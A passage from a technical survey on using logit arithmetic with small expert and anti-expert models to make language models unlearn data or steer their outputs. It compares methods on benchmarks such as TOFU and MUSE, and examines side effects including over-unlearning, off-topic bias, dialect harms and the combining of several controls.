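4. The original model trains on the real passages with these labels, for about 150 steps.

The finished model completed the sentence about best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its familiarity score on 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by up to about 2.6 percentage points. Replacing the names without the subtraction could reach the same familiarity score, but it reduced accuracy more, so the subtraction did help.

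Eldan and Russinovich also found leaks. The model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, although it attributed the school to another author's series, and it still knew the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They judged that someone could know everything that leaked without having read the novels, and released the model so that others could look for more leaks. They also warned that the novels' distinctive names may have made them easier to unlearn than non-fiction.

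### One auxiliary model or two?

Later methods apply the subtraction during generation, without changing the target model. Most tests of them use TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Developers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, developers can easily make the "retrained" model for comparison by fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors. This repeats only the last stage of training. Knowledge that a model learned throughout its early training, as with Harry Potter, could be harder to remove.

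The simplest design has one auxiliary model. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train an assistant to do the opposite of unlearning. It memorises the forget set, and on other text it learns to give every token the same probability. Their method, ULD, subtracts it:

steered logits = target logits − α × assistant logits.

On unrelated text, the assistant's logits are all equal, so softmax cancels them and the target's predictions don't change. The assistant consists of the first eight of the target's 32 layers plus a small set of trainable parameters.

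In a statistical test on TOFU, ULD was indistinguishable from the retrained model at all three sizes of forget set, and the benchmark's overall utility score stayed at 0.62. But utility is an average over several kinds of question. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones for the other 90% fell from 98.2% to 85.9%. ULD also depended on extra training data made from the forget set, consisting of paraphrases and deliberately false versions. Without either, it failed the statistical test badly.

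ULD has no expert, so its formula has no term for how a model without the data would answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and both the target and the assistant assign 99% probability to the true one. At α = 1, the subtraction leaves each answer with 50%. At α = 2, the true one falls to 1%. A model retrained without the data might have guessed it 80% of the time. Ji and colleagues report a similar effect in generated text. After ten rounds of training to forget Newton, their model replied that he had never existed and was a fictional character. They count this as successful forgetting, but a lack of data about Newton would give a model no basis for denying that he existed.

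Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use two copies of a small model and train only one of them:

steered logits = target logits + α × (trained copy's logits − untrained copy's logits).

The copies of the small model start out identical, so the difference between their logits is zero at first. Training then applies an ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient ascent, to the combined output, so that the small model learns an offset that makes the large model forget. This design, called δ-unlearning, requires access to the large model's logits but not its weights.

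However, δ-unlearning inherits the faults of the unlearning method that trains it. Huang and colleagues adjusted each method until its answers about forgotten authors overlapped with the true answers about as much as the retrained model's did. With gradient ascent, the overlap for the authors to be remembered, who resemble the forgotten ones, fell from 96.3% to 41.0% with δ-unlearning and to 51.2% with direct fine-tuning of the large model. For real authors, who resemble the forgotten ones less, the overlap was higher with δ-unlearning (75.0%) than with direct fine-tuning (52.3%).

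UCD, by Suriyakumar and colleagues, trains each auxiliary model by ordinary fine-tuning, one on the retain set and one on the forget set:

steered logits = target logits + α × (retain-set model's logits − forget-set model's logits).

Here the expert does provide an estimate of what a model trained without the data would output. If the proportionality condition holds, the combination with the right α matches the retrained model exactly.

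The UCD experiments used MUSE News, a benchmark of BBC articles published after Llama 2's training cutoff. The target was Llama-2-13B, and the auxiliary models were versions of Llama-2-7B. The table also includes NPO, a relative of DPO that trains a model to assign lower probability to the text in the forget set. The version tested here also trains on the retain set.

| Measure | Retrained | UCD | NPO | Gradient ascent |
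|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing forgotten articles word for word | 21.0 | 20.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions about forgotten articles | 38.1 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 0.0 |
| Questions about retained articles | 46.2 | 43.9 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Signs that articles were in the training data | 0.0 | 9.6 | 64.6 | 59.0 |

The best score in each row is the one closest to the retrained model's, even on material the model is meant to forget. By that standard, UCD did much better than the other methods. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that it appeared to have forgotten everything.

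In another of their tests, with Llama-2-70B as the target and Llama-2-13B auxiliary models, UCD's utility on TOFU was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues present this as an improvement and attribute it to the way contrastive methods improve text. The higher utility may well help in practice, but it also means that the combination was not behaving like the retrained model.

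A suitable expert isn't always available either. The UCD paper left out the benchmark's Harry Potter task because every Llama 2 model might already know the books. When the output of another unlearning method replaced the clean expert, UCD improved on methods that were already fairly good but hardly helped poor ones. A version of UCD that only lowers logits, much like the ReLU in the Harry Potter method, tended to do better in this setting.

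### Divergence decoding

The most detailed tests are in Merchant and Levy's *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which extends their work on financial forecasts and compares two rules. The linear rule is ordinary logit arithmetic. The rank rule blocks the k tokens that the anti-expert scores highest relative to the expert and leaves the other logits unchanged.

The rank rule ignores the size of the logit difference, so there is no α to set. But it forbids k tokens in every context, including contexts unrelated to the forget set. This is harmless when the target would rarely choose the forbidden tokens, but it does more damage as k grows. On TOFU, utility fell from 0.98 at k = 1 to 0.71 at k = 1,000.

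In the TOFU tests, the target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the auxiliary models had 1 billion parameters. The expert was trained on the retain set, and the anti-expert on both the retain and forget sets. The next table gives three scores and their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Forgetting measures how little the model reveals of the forget set. Privacy measures how hard it is to tell from the model's predictions that the forget set was used in training. Utility measures performance on everything else, and the target's own score is 1.

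| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Linear rule, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rank rule, k = 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Harry Potter method | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
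| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| δ-unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The linear rule comes very close to the retrained model on all three scores, though its α was chosen by a sweep on the same benchmark. The rank rule has the highest overall score, but only because it reveals less than a model that never saw the data, so it is worse at the original aim of matching such a model. Its privacy score also needs some caution because Merchant and Levy modified the rule for this measurement. Forbidding tokens outright would have made the score meaningless, so they gave the forbidden tokens the logit of the kth most likely token instead.

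The older methods performed worse than their own papers suggest. The Harry Potter method preserved utility but left clear traces of the forget set. ULD lost more than half of its overall utility here, though it had lost none in Ji and colleagues' tests. The two papers use different models and measures, and ULD's results may have been hard to reproduce because the method needs carefully made training data.

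The results on MUSE News were less impressive. Merchant and Levy's method did slightly better than the strongest alternatives on questions about the articles, but worse than some of them at preventing word-for-word recall. Merchant and Levy suggest that simple filters already catch copied text well, and that auxiliary models help most when a question requires some understanding.

Increasing the auxiliary models from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the linear rule's best overall score on TOFU only from 0.78 to 0.79, though a similar increase helped more on MUSE. Simple trigram models worked surprisingly well in some MUSE tests but failed almost completely on TOFU. Most of the MUSE questions they handled well closely resembled the articles. Trigram models may therefore be a way to stop a model from reciting text using very little compute, but they can't make it forget what the text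 says.

Auxiliary models from other families need a mapping between vocabularies. Merchant and Levy report that these models stay close to the same-family results, but the best overall scores on TOFU with OLMo, Gemma and Qwen were between 0.56 and 0.59, well below 0.78 and also below gradient ascent.

They also used the method to make an image generator forget half of its dog breeds. At α = 1, a model that judged the pictures recognised the forgotten breeds 20% of the time, down from 97%, while the other breeds were unaffected. Doubling α changed nothing, but α = 5 lowered the figure to 1%. At that setting, judges preferred the new pictures of forgotten breeds to the originals only 31% of the time.

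### Forgetting too much

Over-unlearning means making the forgotten material less likely than the retrained model would. This may be welcome for toxic text, but it introduces a new error into forecasts. Merchant and Levy give the example of testing how a model would have invested before the 2008 financial crisis. If people at the time saw a 20% chance of a recession, a model that has forgotten the crisis should also estimate 20%, but over-unlearning will make its estimate too low.

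Too high an α can cause this even when the auxiliary models supply exactly the right correction, as in the earlier example of the name the model was meant to forget.

Over-unlearning is also bad for privacy. If a model assigns certain passages much lower probability than comparable text it wasn't trained on, an observer can infer that someone singled them out. The privacy score is therefore a useful check on α, because it is low when the model has forgotten either too little or too much. The figures below are for the linear rule on TOFU with the 1-billion-parameter pair.

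| α | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The forgetting score keeps rising, and utility hardly changes until α passes 2, so a user could not tell from either score that α was too high. Privacy peaks sharply at an α of around 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the 3-billion-parameter pair, which suggests that the smaller pair's difference was in roughly the right direction but too weak. When Fu and colleagues transferred training in mathematics, however, the smaller pair worked best at a lower weight, so the best α for one kind of task is evidently not a reliable guide to the best α for another.

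The best α can even differ within a benchmark. On MUSE, the balance between forgetting too much and too little was also best at an α of about 1.5, but for answering questions, the best values were 0.8 with the 1.3-billion-parameter pair and 1.0 with a 2.7-billion-parameter pair. If some α turned the target into the retrained model, that α would be best on every measure. The disagreement suggests that the combination resembles the retrained model in different respects at different values of α.

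### Asking the same question many times

Many unlearning tests check only the model's most likely answer. Subtraction with the linear rule lowers the probability of a forgotten answer without making it zero, so the answer may still appear if someone asks often enough. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk as the expected leakage of the most revealing answer among k samples.

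Drawing only k samples would give a noisy estimate, so they draw n = 200 and work out what an average set of k would contain. If c of the n answers reveal the secret, then

chance of at least one leak in k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose two of the 200 answers leak. The chance is 1% for a single sample and 87% for a set of 128.

They applied this to versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained on TOFU and sampled answers at full randomness. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

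| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The retrained model can't leak information it never saw, so its score of 0.62 must come from lucky guesses and errors by the judge. Other models should therefore be assessed by how far their scores are from the retrained model's. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own unlearning method scores 0.04 at 128 samples. They count this as success, which is right if the aim is to prevent leaks. But a model that almost never guesses right in 128 attempts is avoiding the answer, and the retrained model can't do that because it never learned the answer.

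None of the methods in their table uses logit arithmetic. Merchant and Levy ran the same kind of test on their own two rules, again with TOFU, and found that both remained competitive under repeated sampling. A third version, a single model trained to imitate the linear rule, matched the retrained model.

### Training one model on the steered output

The third version uses distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the combination of three models, and the student starts as a copy of the target. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and the teacher's at each position in the forget set. Afterwards, the student runs without the auxiliary models.

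The Harry Potter method similarly trained the model on labels taken from adjusted logits, but each label was a single token. Distillation instead trains the student on probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so the student can learn to give several answers about equal probability, as a model not trained on the data often would.

Distillation kept most of the effect. On TOFU, the student's overall score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the linear rule and 0.02 for the original target. The student scored lower than the linear rule on forgetting (0.51 vs. 0.56), privacy (0.89 vs. 0.95) and utility (0.95 vs. 1.00), but it still beat every other method in the comparison that changes the target's weights. Many training settings worked on TOFU, but good settings were harder to find on MUSE.

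Whether distillation saves computation depends on how much the model will be used. By Merchant and Levy's formula, it does so once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains, assuming an 8-billion-parameter target, auxiliary models of 1 billion parameters each and ten passes over the forget set. For a single financial study, continuing to steer the model may take less computation.

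The teacher can also be the same model with a prompt added. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) prompts a model to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter, then trains a student, a copy without the prompt, to match the prompted model's highest logits. The training needs only questions about the books, not passages from them. For one question about Harry Potter, the student's top tokens changed from names in the books to openings such as "Unfortunately". The method aims to produce clear refusals, so we shouldn't expect its students to resemble a model retrained without the books, which would mostly guess.

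### Suppressed or removed?

Logit arithmetic doesn't change the target's weights unless someone distils the steered behaviour into them. Until then, running the target alone or setting α to 0 restores everything the subtraction suppressed. This may be acceptable for a company that lets users see only the steered output, but it offers no protection when the model's weights are public.

Subtraction is also an odd way to meet a deletion request, because in UCD and divergence decoding the anti-expert is itself a model trained on the forget set, and the operator has to keep it for the method to work. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their method as permanent deletion of data. Even full retraining leaves some privacy risk. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that comparing models from before and after unlearning can reveal the removed data.

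Distillation changes the weights, but that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. As evidence that their student is more than superficially different, Merchant and Levy cite its performance under repeated sampling and a training signal that was strongest in the middle layers, where earlier research often located factual knowledge. But repeated sampling tests only the model's outputs, and the training signal shows where learning would push the weights, not what remains in them afterwards. Merchant and Levy didn't test how easily the student could relearn the material.

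Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, under conditions more favourable than those of any real unlearning method. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. The first learned to match the oracle's predictions almost perfectly on both languages. They then trained the oracle and both students on Korean text.

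The formerly bilingual student learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened when the team removed multiplication and division from a model that could do all four arithmetic operations. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still contains most of what it was supposed to forget.

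Merchant and Levy's student starts from the target's weights, so it is like the formerly bilingual model. Even if it matched the retrained model perfectly, it could still have the knowledge, in which case a modest amount of further training might well restore it.

Starting the student from random weights avoids the problem but takes nearly as much computation as training a new model. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues also tried partly overwriting an unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairing it by distillation. More noise made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained without the data, using 60–80% as much computation. The method also slowed a 2-billion-parameter model's relearning of knowledge relevant to weapons, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by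 almost five percentage points. The team thinks the score fell because they had the resources for only a short repair.

The teachers came from three other unlearning methods. A steered combination could also serve as a teacher, since the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. It would still need to balance forgetting and retaining well. In the arithmetic test, the unlearning method with the worst balance also produced the student that relearned most easily.

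## What happens on inputs the auxiliary models were not trained for?

Most experiments with logit arithmetic test the auxiliary models on text much like their training data. On TOFU, for example, the questions to be forgotten are about the same invented authors as the anti-expert's training data. Chat model users ask about anything, and the formula adds the logit difference at every token, whether or not the auxiliary models learned anything useful about the subject.

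### Four ways conditions can change

The prompt may be unlike the auxiliary models' training data. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can make a toxicity classifier fail. Toxic posts on an internet forum may contain more grammatical mistakes than civil ones, so a classifier trained on those posts can learn to treat good grammar as a sign of civility. If a language model always writes grammatically, the classifier will fail to catch its toxic text.

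The experiments used classifiers to filter finished text, but the argument also applies to logit arithmetic. GeDi estimates a text's class from the ratio of its probabilities under two opposing control codes. Any expert and anti-expert form a classifier in the same way, so they can learn the same misleading grammatical cue.

Steered text can also drift away from what the small models were trained on. After a few hundred tokens, the context may be a passage that none of the three models would have generated alone. The logit difference may then be wrong, and each wrong token moves the context further from the training data.

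The auxiliary models may differ in more than the intended behaviour, for instance in how long they were trained or how their training data was formatted. The intended difference may be large enough to hide these accidental ones on inputs like their training data, but it may disappear on unfamiliar inputs, leaving only the accidental differences.

Finally, someone may update the target but keep the old pair. Suppose the pair multiplies the odds of a refusal by nine, which raises the original target's refusal rate from 10% to 50%. If the new version already refuses 50% of the time, the same pair raises its rate to 90%.

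### Why the difference should vanish off topic, and often doesn't

A control that concerns one subject should change nothing in text about other subjects. On that text, the difference between the auxiliary models' logits must be the same for every token, so that softmax cancels it. Two copies of one model would meet this condition if fine-tuning altered their predictions only on relevant text. But fine-tuning changes parameters that the model uses for all text, and it corrects errors only on its own examples. If every example is about cakes, nothing in training stops the model from making "cake" more likely everywhere.

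In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) showed how common this is by running fine-tuned models and their original versions on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position, they subtracted the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and listed the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The table shows how often some tokens made the list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any given token would make the list 0.1% of the time by chance.

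| What fine-tuning taught | Token | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about how AI reward models score answers | "AI" | 60.6% |
| The same | "Kotlin" (a programming language) | 14.9% |
| The same | "chocolate" | 12.5% |
| A persona that loves mathematics | "mathematics" | 79.5% |
| A game in which the model must not say "smile" | "photographers" | 51.8% |
| The same | a dash joined to "you" | 55.1% |

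"Kotlin" and "chocolate" appear because one false belief concerned Kotlin code and another concerned recipes. The dash, which is unrelated to smiling, probably reflects the style of the training text. Similarly, a model that learned false facts from synthetic documents favoured fragments of words in capitals, which came from the documents' headings.

The result also depends on the text used for the test. One of the false beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. Colour words topped the list of tokens when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, but were not among the leading tokens on ordinary web text. A pair that looks harmless in English can therefore have a bias that appears only in another language.

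Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had found similar traces inside 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activations with those of its original version over the first few tokens of unrelated text, and the average difference indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. They suspect that overfitting is the cause, because a model can reduce its training error by constantly representing a theme that every training example shares.

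To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that carried the trace with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them, which suggests that the trace had been harming those predictions. In the third, a Gemma model, predictions on unrelated text got slightly worse, but the model's internal representations had shifted so much that almost any such replacement was disruptive.

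### What this implies for steering

Neither team used these pairs for logit arithmetic, so their effect on steering is an inference. Proxy-tuning uses the same logit difference that Kocher and colleagues measured. If that difference favours the training topic on unrelated text, adding it to the target model's logits will push the output towards that topic, and more strongly as the weight rises.

Suppose the target gives "cake" a probability of 1 in 100,000 in a sentence about the weather, and the pair's logit difference is 2 for "cake" and 0 for every other token. At α = 1, the probability rises to only 7 in 100,000. At α = 3 it is 0.4%, and if that held at every position, about a third of 100-token texts would mention cake. At α = 5 it is 18%. A plausibility cut-off would block "cake" here, but it wouldn't stop "chocolate" from appearing too often in recipes, where it is a plausible ingredient.

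The bias may also not be visible in the generated text. A token can be among the 100 that rose most and still have a low final probability, and Kocher and colleagues point out that a steered text can lose coherence before very unlikely tokens appear. At moderate weights, the bias may only slightly favor some words over others that fit equally well.

Pairs with broad training are probably safer. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the subject matter after ordinary chat training. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also helped a lot, even at one part to ten, although one model then learned its intended facts less well. But Kocher and colleagues could still identify the topic in some mixed-data models where the activation method had failed.

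Broad training can also make a model favor particular words. In a 70B Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, the tokens that rose most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These are useful when starting a mathematics problem, but less so when writing a letter to a bank.

### Training the pair for the job it will do

Some accidental differences between the expert and anti-expert are avoidable. In TOFU, the retain set is about nine times as large as the forget set. Training one model on each would have given the two very different amounts of fine-tuning, and the contrast between them would have partly reflected that. Merchant and Levy therefore trained the anti-expert on both sets. On MUSE, however, they trained each model on a separate set. They didn't run both designs on the same benchmark, so we can't tell how much matching the amount of fine-tuning contributed.

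Even a well-matched pair can overcorrect, because the small model is trained alone but its logits are then combined with the large model's. Suppose the correct probability for some answer is 80%. The large model already gives it 80%, and the small untuned model gives it 50%. Training raises the small model's probability to 80%, which multiplies the odds by four. Adding that change to the large model's logits raises its probability from the correct 80% to 94%.

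He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, put the small model into the sum during training as well. CPT stands for consistent proxy tuning. For each training example, it computes

combined logits = trainable small model + w × (large untuned − small untuned),

measures the error of the combined prediction, and updates only the trainable small model. With w = 1 this is the same sum that proxy-tuning uses to generate text. In the example above, the combined prediction is already right, so training would leave the small model alone.

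They tested this on six language tasks, with Llama-2-7B as the small model and Llama-2-13B as the large one.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13B untuned | 54.9% |
| 7B tuned alone | 70.6% |
| 13B with ordinary proxy-tuning | 70.6% |
| 13B with consistent proxy tuning | 73.0% |
| 13B tuned directly | 76.5% |

On average, ordinary proxy-tuning did no better than the small tuned model alone, and it did worse on three of the six tasks. The consistent version beat the small model on all six and closed about 40% of the remaining gap to direct tuning.

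Consistency also requires the same weight w in training and in use. On a set of hard science questions, a model trained at w = 0.2 scored 32% when used at w = 2, while one trained and used at w = 2 scored 58%. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* also finds that the two weights should match, and warns that too high a weight in training can cause the small model to learn the large model's noise.

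Consistent proxy tuning doesn't prevent drift, because the small model still trains on prepared examples rather than on text the combined models generate. It could also make updates riskier, because the small model learns corrections for one target model.

### Dialects

The clearest evidence of harm on unfamiliar inputs comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways and compared the results on African-American English and White-aligned English, using tweets with the same content in each. Only one of these methods, GeDi, combines next-token probabilities from two models. The others were further training on non-toxic text, editing the model's hidden states, and generating ten texts and keeping the least toxic.

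Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on those in White-aligned English. As the strength of GeDi increased, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity can exaggerate such effects, because a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate it. But human raters who compared short continuations from GeDi and ordinary GPT-2 also preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-aligned English ones.

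Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minority groups, so toxic data mentions those groups unusually often. If a harmless dialect word has a probability of 1% under the expert and 3% under the anti-expert, logit arithmetic cuts its weight to a third at α = 1 and a ninth at α = 2. All four methods showed the bias, so subtraction isn't the root cause, but a higher α makes the bias worse.

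DExperts was trained on similar comments and probably has the same fault, but no comparable test seems to exist. *Goodtriever* (2023), which replaces the two auxiliary models with searches through toxic and non-toxic examples, didn't test for bias against marginalised groups either.

### Other languages

In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts in nine languages with mGPT, a multilingual model. When the auxiliary models were trained on comments originally written in six widely used languages, the average worst-of-25 toxicity score fell 28%, from 0.37 to 0.27. The reduction ranged from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian.

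The comments for Arabic, Hindi and Korean had to be translated from English. Toxicity in these three languages fell by only about 12% when the same comments were translated into every language, but by 43% when different comments were translated into each. The auxiliary models evidently benefited from seeing a wider range of comments, even though each comment appeared in only one language.

Changing the order in which languages were added to the training data shifted DExperts' scores by 0.10 on average, as much as the whole reduction in the six-language test. Scores are also hard to compare across languages, because Perspective API doesn't score all languages the same way.

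*The Power of Question Translation Training in Multilingual Reasoning* (2024) used a tuned and an untuned Llama-2-13B to steer the 70B model on school math problems in ten languages. The combination averaged 61.8%, compared with 57.1% for the tuned 13B model alone and 63.0% for a 70B model with the same training. However, the languages weren't new to the pair, because its training included translated questions. Outside English, a 13B model trained without those questions scored 41.2%, compared with 55.7% for one trained with them, so a pair trained only on English problems would probably have helped the 70B model much less. The experiment didn't include such a pair.

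The paper's tuned 7B model also answered questions in the other nine languages almost entirely in English. Steering with that model may well make the target model answer in English too, and the benchmark wouldn't show this because it scores only the final number.

*Apollo* (2024) used a small medical model to steer a larger one in six languages. Scores improved in every language except English.

### Where tests are missing

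The best direct evidence on new subjects is still the DExperts experiment that trained on film reviews and steered ordinary web text. Nobody seems to have measured how a pair trained on mathematics affects answers to questions about cooking. Fine-tuned models suggest one effect to look for. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a model tuned on answers from an engineering forum described cooking as a physical process involving heat and fat. An expert tuned this way could make a steered recipe read like an engineer's answer without making any sentence wrong.

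There is also no clear test of drift. Such a test would keep the task fixed and measure the logit difference as answers get longer. The closest thing to a remedy is the extra training that Zhang and colleagues gave their small reasoning model. In an early version of their work, this training increased the relative gain over the target model from 26% to 29% on four sets of mathematics problems. But each solution used in the training was generated by a single model, so the small model was still not trained on text generated by the combined models.

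A pair can work on a target model it wasn't made for. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from another developer, and the combination consistently beat both Llama and the small tuned model. However, this Llama model had no post-training, so there was little risk of applying the same correction twice. The risk is greater when a chat model is updated and the new version has already learned part of what the pair adds, but there seems to be no published test of that case.

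### Checks a user can run

A user can check for off-topic effects before generating any text by running all three models on a few hundred documents about subjects the control shouldn't affect, then computing the KL divergence of the steered distribution from the target model's at each position. The divergence should be close to zero and far below its value on relevant text. Small values still matter, because 0.01 nats per token adds up to about 5 nats over a 500-token answer. The highest values are worth checking as well as the average, because a control can badly distort a few positions while barely affecting the rest.

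KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its content. To see what changed, the user can list the tokens whose logits rise most often, as in Diff Mining. Kocher and colleagues found that it was enough to use the top 100 tokens at each of 30 positions in each of 1,000 documents. The documents should include every language the system will handle. The user can also list the tokens that gain the most probability, to see which changes are likely to appear in the output.

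Training is noisy, so some difference will remain even between well-matched models. To estimate how much, the user can train two copies of the small model on the same data in different random orders and use them as a dummy pair. If the real pair changes unrelated text no more than the dummy pair does, the change is probably noise.

Checks on existing documents can't detect drift, so the user also needs to generate long steered answers and plot the KL divergence by position. A steady rise would be a warning sign, especially if the text becomes repetitive at the same point. To test dialects, the user can write the same prompts in two dialects and compare both the divergence and the quality of the answers.

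After every update to the target model, the user should measure its behaviour at α = 0 and then repeat these checks. If the updated model already does much of what the pair was meant to add, the old weight is probably too high.

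## Can several of these controls be used at once?

A company that wants a polite, formal and safe chatbot might already have a pair of auxiliary models for each attribute. Combining them takes no new machinery, because each pair adds one more term to the sum:

steered logits = target logits + α₁ × (first logit difference) + α₂ × (second logit difference).

A word that both controls favour gets both increases. Whether it should depends on how the two attributes are related.

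### When adding is correct

Suppose a letter can open with "Dear" or "Hey". The table gives invented figures for how the target's letters would turn out after each opening.

| The finished letter is | After "Dear" | After "Hey" |
|---|---|---|
| polite | 74% | 10% |
| formal | 74% | 10% |
| both | 61% | 5% |

By Bayes' rule, asking for a polite letter multiplies the odds of "Dear" against "Hey" by 74/10, or 7.4, which raises the logit of "Dear" by 2 nats. Asking for a formal letter does the same. Adding the two controls therefore raises the logit by 4 nats and multiplies the odds by about 55. But the correct factor for a letter that is both polite and formal is 61/5, or about 12, which is 2.5 nats. Addition gives 1.5 nats too many because the two attributes overlap by that amount and it counts the overlap twice. If the target opens with "Dear" 5% of the time, the correct combination raises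 this to 39% and addition raises it to 74%.

Adding the two logit differences would be correct if politeness and formality were independent among the possible letters. In that case, 55% of letters after "Dear" and 1% after "Hey" would have both attributes, and the ratio would be 55. The logit differences are the same in both cases, so checking whether addition is correct requires letters labelled for both attributes.

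Lowering the weights doesn't solve the problem. Setting both to 0.625 would give "Dear" the correct 2.5 nats, but a word that only politeness favours would get 1.25 nats instead of 2. A better solution is to train the second control on text that already has the first attribute. Among polite letters, 82% of those beginning with "Dear" and 50% of those beginning with "Hey" are formal, a ratio of about 1.65, or 0.5 nats. An expert trained on polite, formal letters and an anti-expert trained on all polite letters would ideally add exactly this 0.5 nats. But the second control would then be made for use with the first, and much of the appeal of logit arithmetic is that people can mix controls freely.

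For whole texts, the condition is easier to meet. If attributes a and b are independent given the finished text, then

P(text | a and b) ∝ P(text | a) × P(text | b) / P(text).

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran et al., 2025) points out that this independence is automatic when the finished output determines whether it has each attribute. If a complete letter determines whether it is polite, also knowing that it is formal adds no information about its politeness. A sampler that picks one token at a time also needs the attributes to be independent given every partial text, and in the example they aren't independent after the first word. Sequential Monte Carlo could correct this because it targets the whole-text product.

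Even the whole-text formula can't produce a combination to which the component models assign zero probability. Bradley and colleagues demonstrated this with image models that each drew one object at a particular location. They added the models and subtracted one that drew a single object at a random location. The resulting images often contained no objects. Subtracting a model of empty backgrounds instead worked for several objects, though quality fell as the number of objects grew. The difference between each object's model and the background model changes only the area around that object, so the differences hardly interact. The parallel in text would be two controls that affect different words.

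*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) tested three controls that are close to independent. Given the first line of a couplet from Shakespeare's sonnets, GPT-2 Medium had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. For each property, a small classifier predicted from the unfinished line whether the finished line would have it, and the method added the three classifiers' log-probabilities to GPT-2's logits. The line met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-2 alone and 21% for a version fine-tuned for all three. The average grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

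Most attributes that people want to control are less separate than metre and rhyme. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that fill in text in any order, lists the 20 internal features that matter most for each attribute. In 22 of 42 pairs of attributes, the two lists shared at least one feature, though the average overlap was only about one feature. Small overlaps can still add up. *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how much each newly written word supports a prediction elsewhere in the text. Where several words supported the same prediction, adding their separate effects gave a logit margin of about 5.5, while the true margin was about 3.5. The study measured the effects of words rather than controls, but adding the effects of overlapping controls could cause the same kind of double counting.

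### Model arithmetic

Dekoninck and colleagues derived the weighted sum from a single objective. Given distributions Q₁ to Q_n and weights λ₁ to λ_n, find the distribution P that minimises

Σ λ_i KL(P ‖ Q_i).

If Λ is the sum of the weights, the solution is

log P(v) = (1/Λ) × Σ λ_i log Q_i(v) + constant.

The proof rewrites the objective as Λ times the KL divergence between P and this solution, plus a constant. When Λ is positive, the objective is smallest when P equals the solution. Individual weights can be negative, which pushes P away from the corresponding distributions. But if their total, Λ, were negative, minimizing the objective would mean moving P as far as possible from the solution, which has no useful answer.

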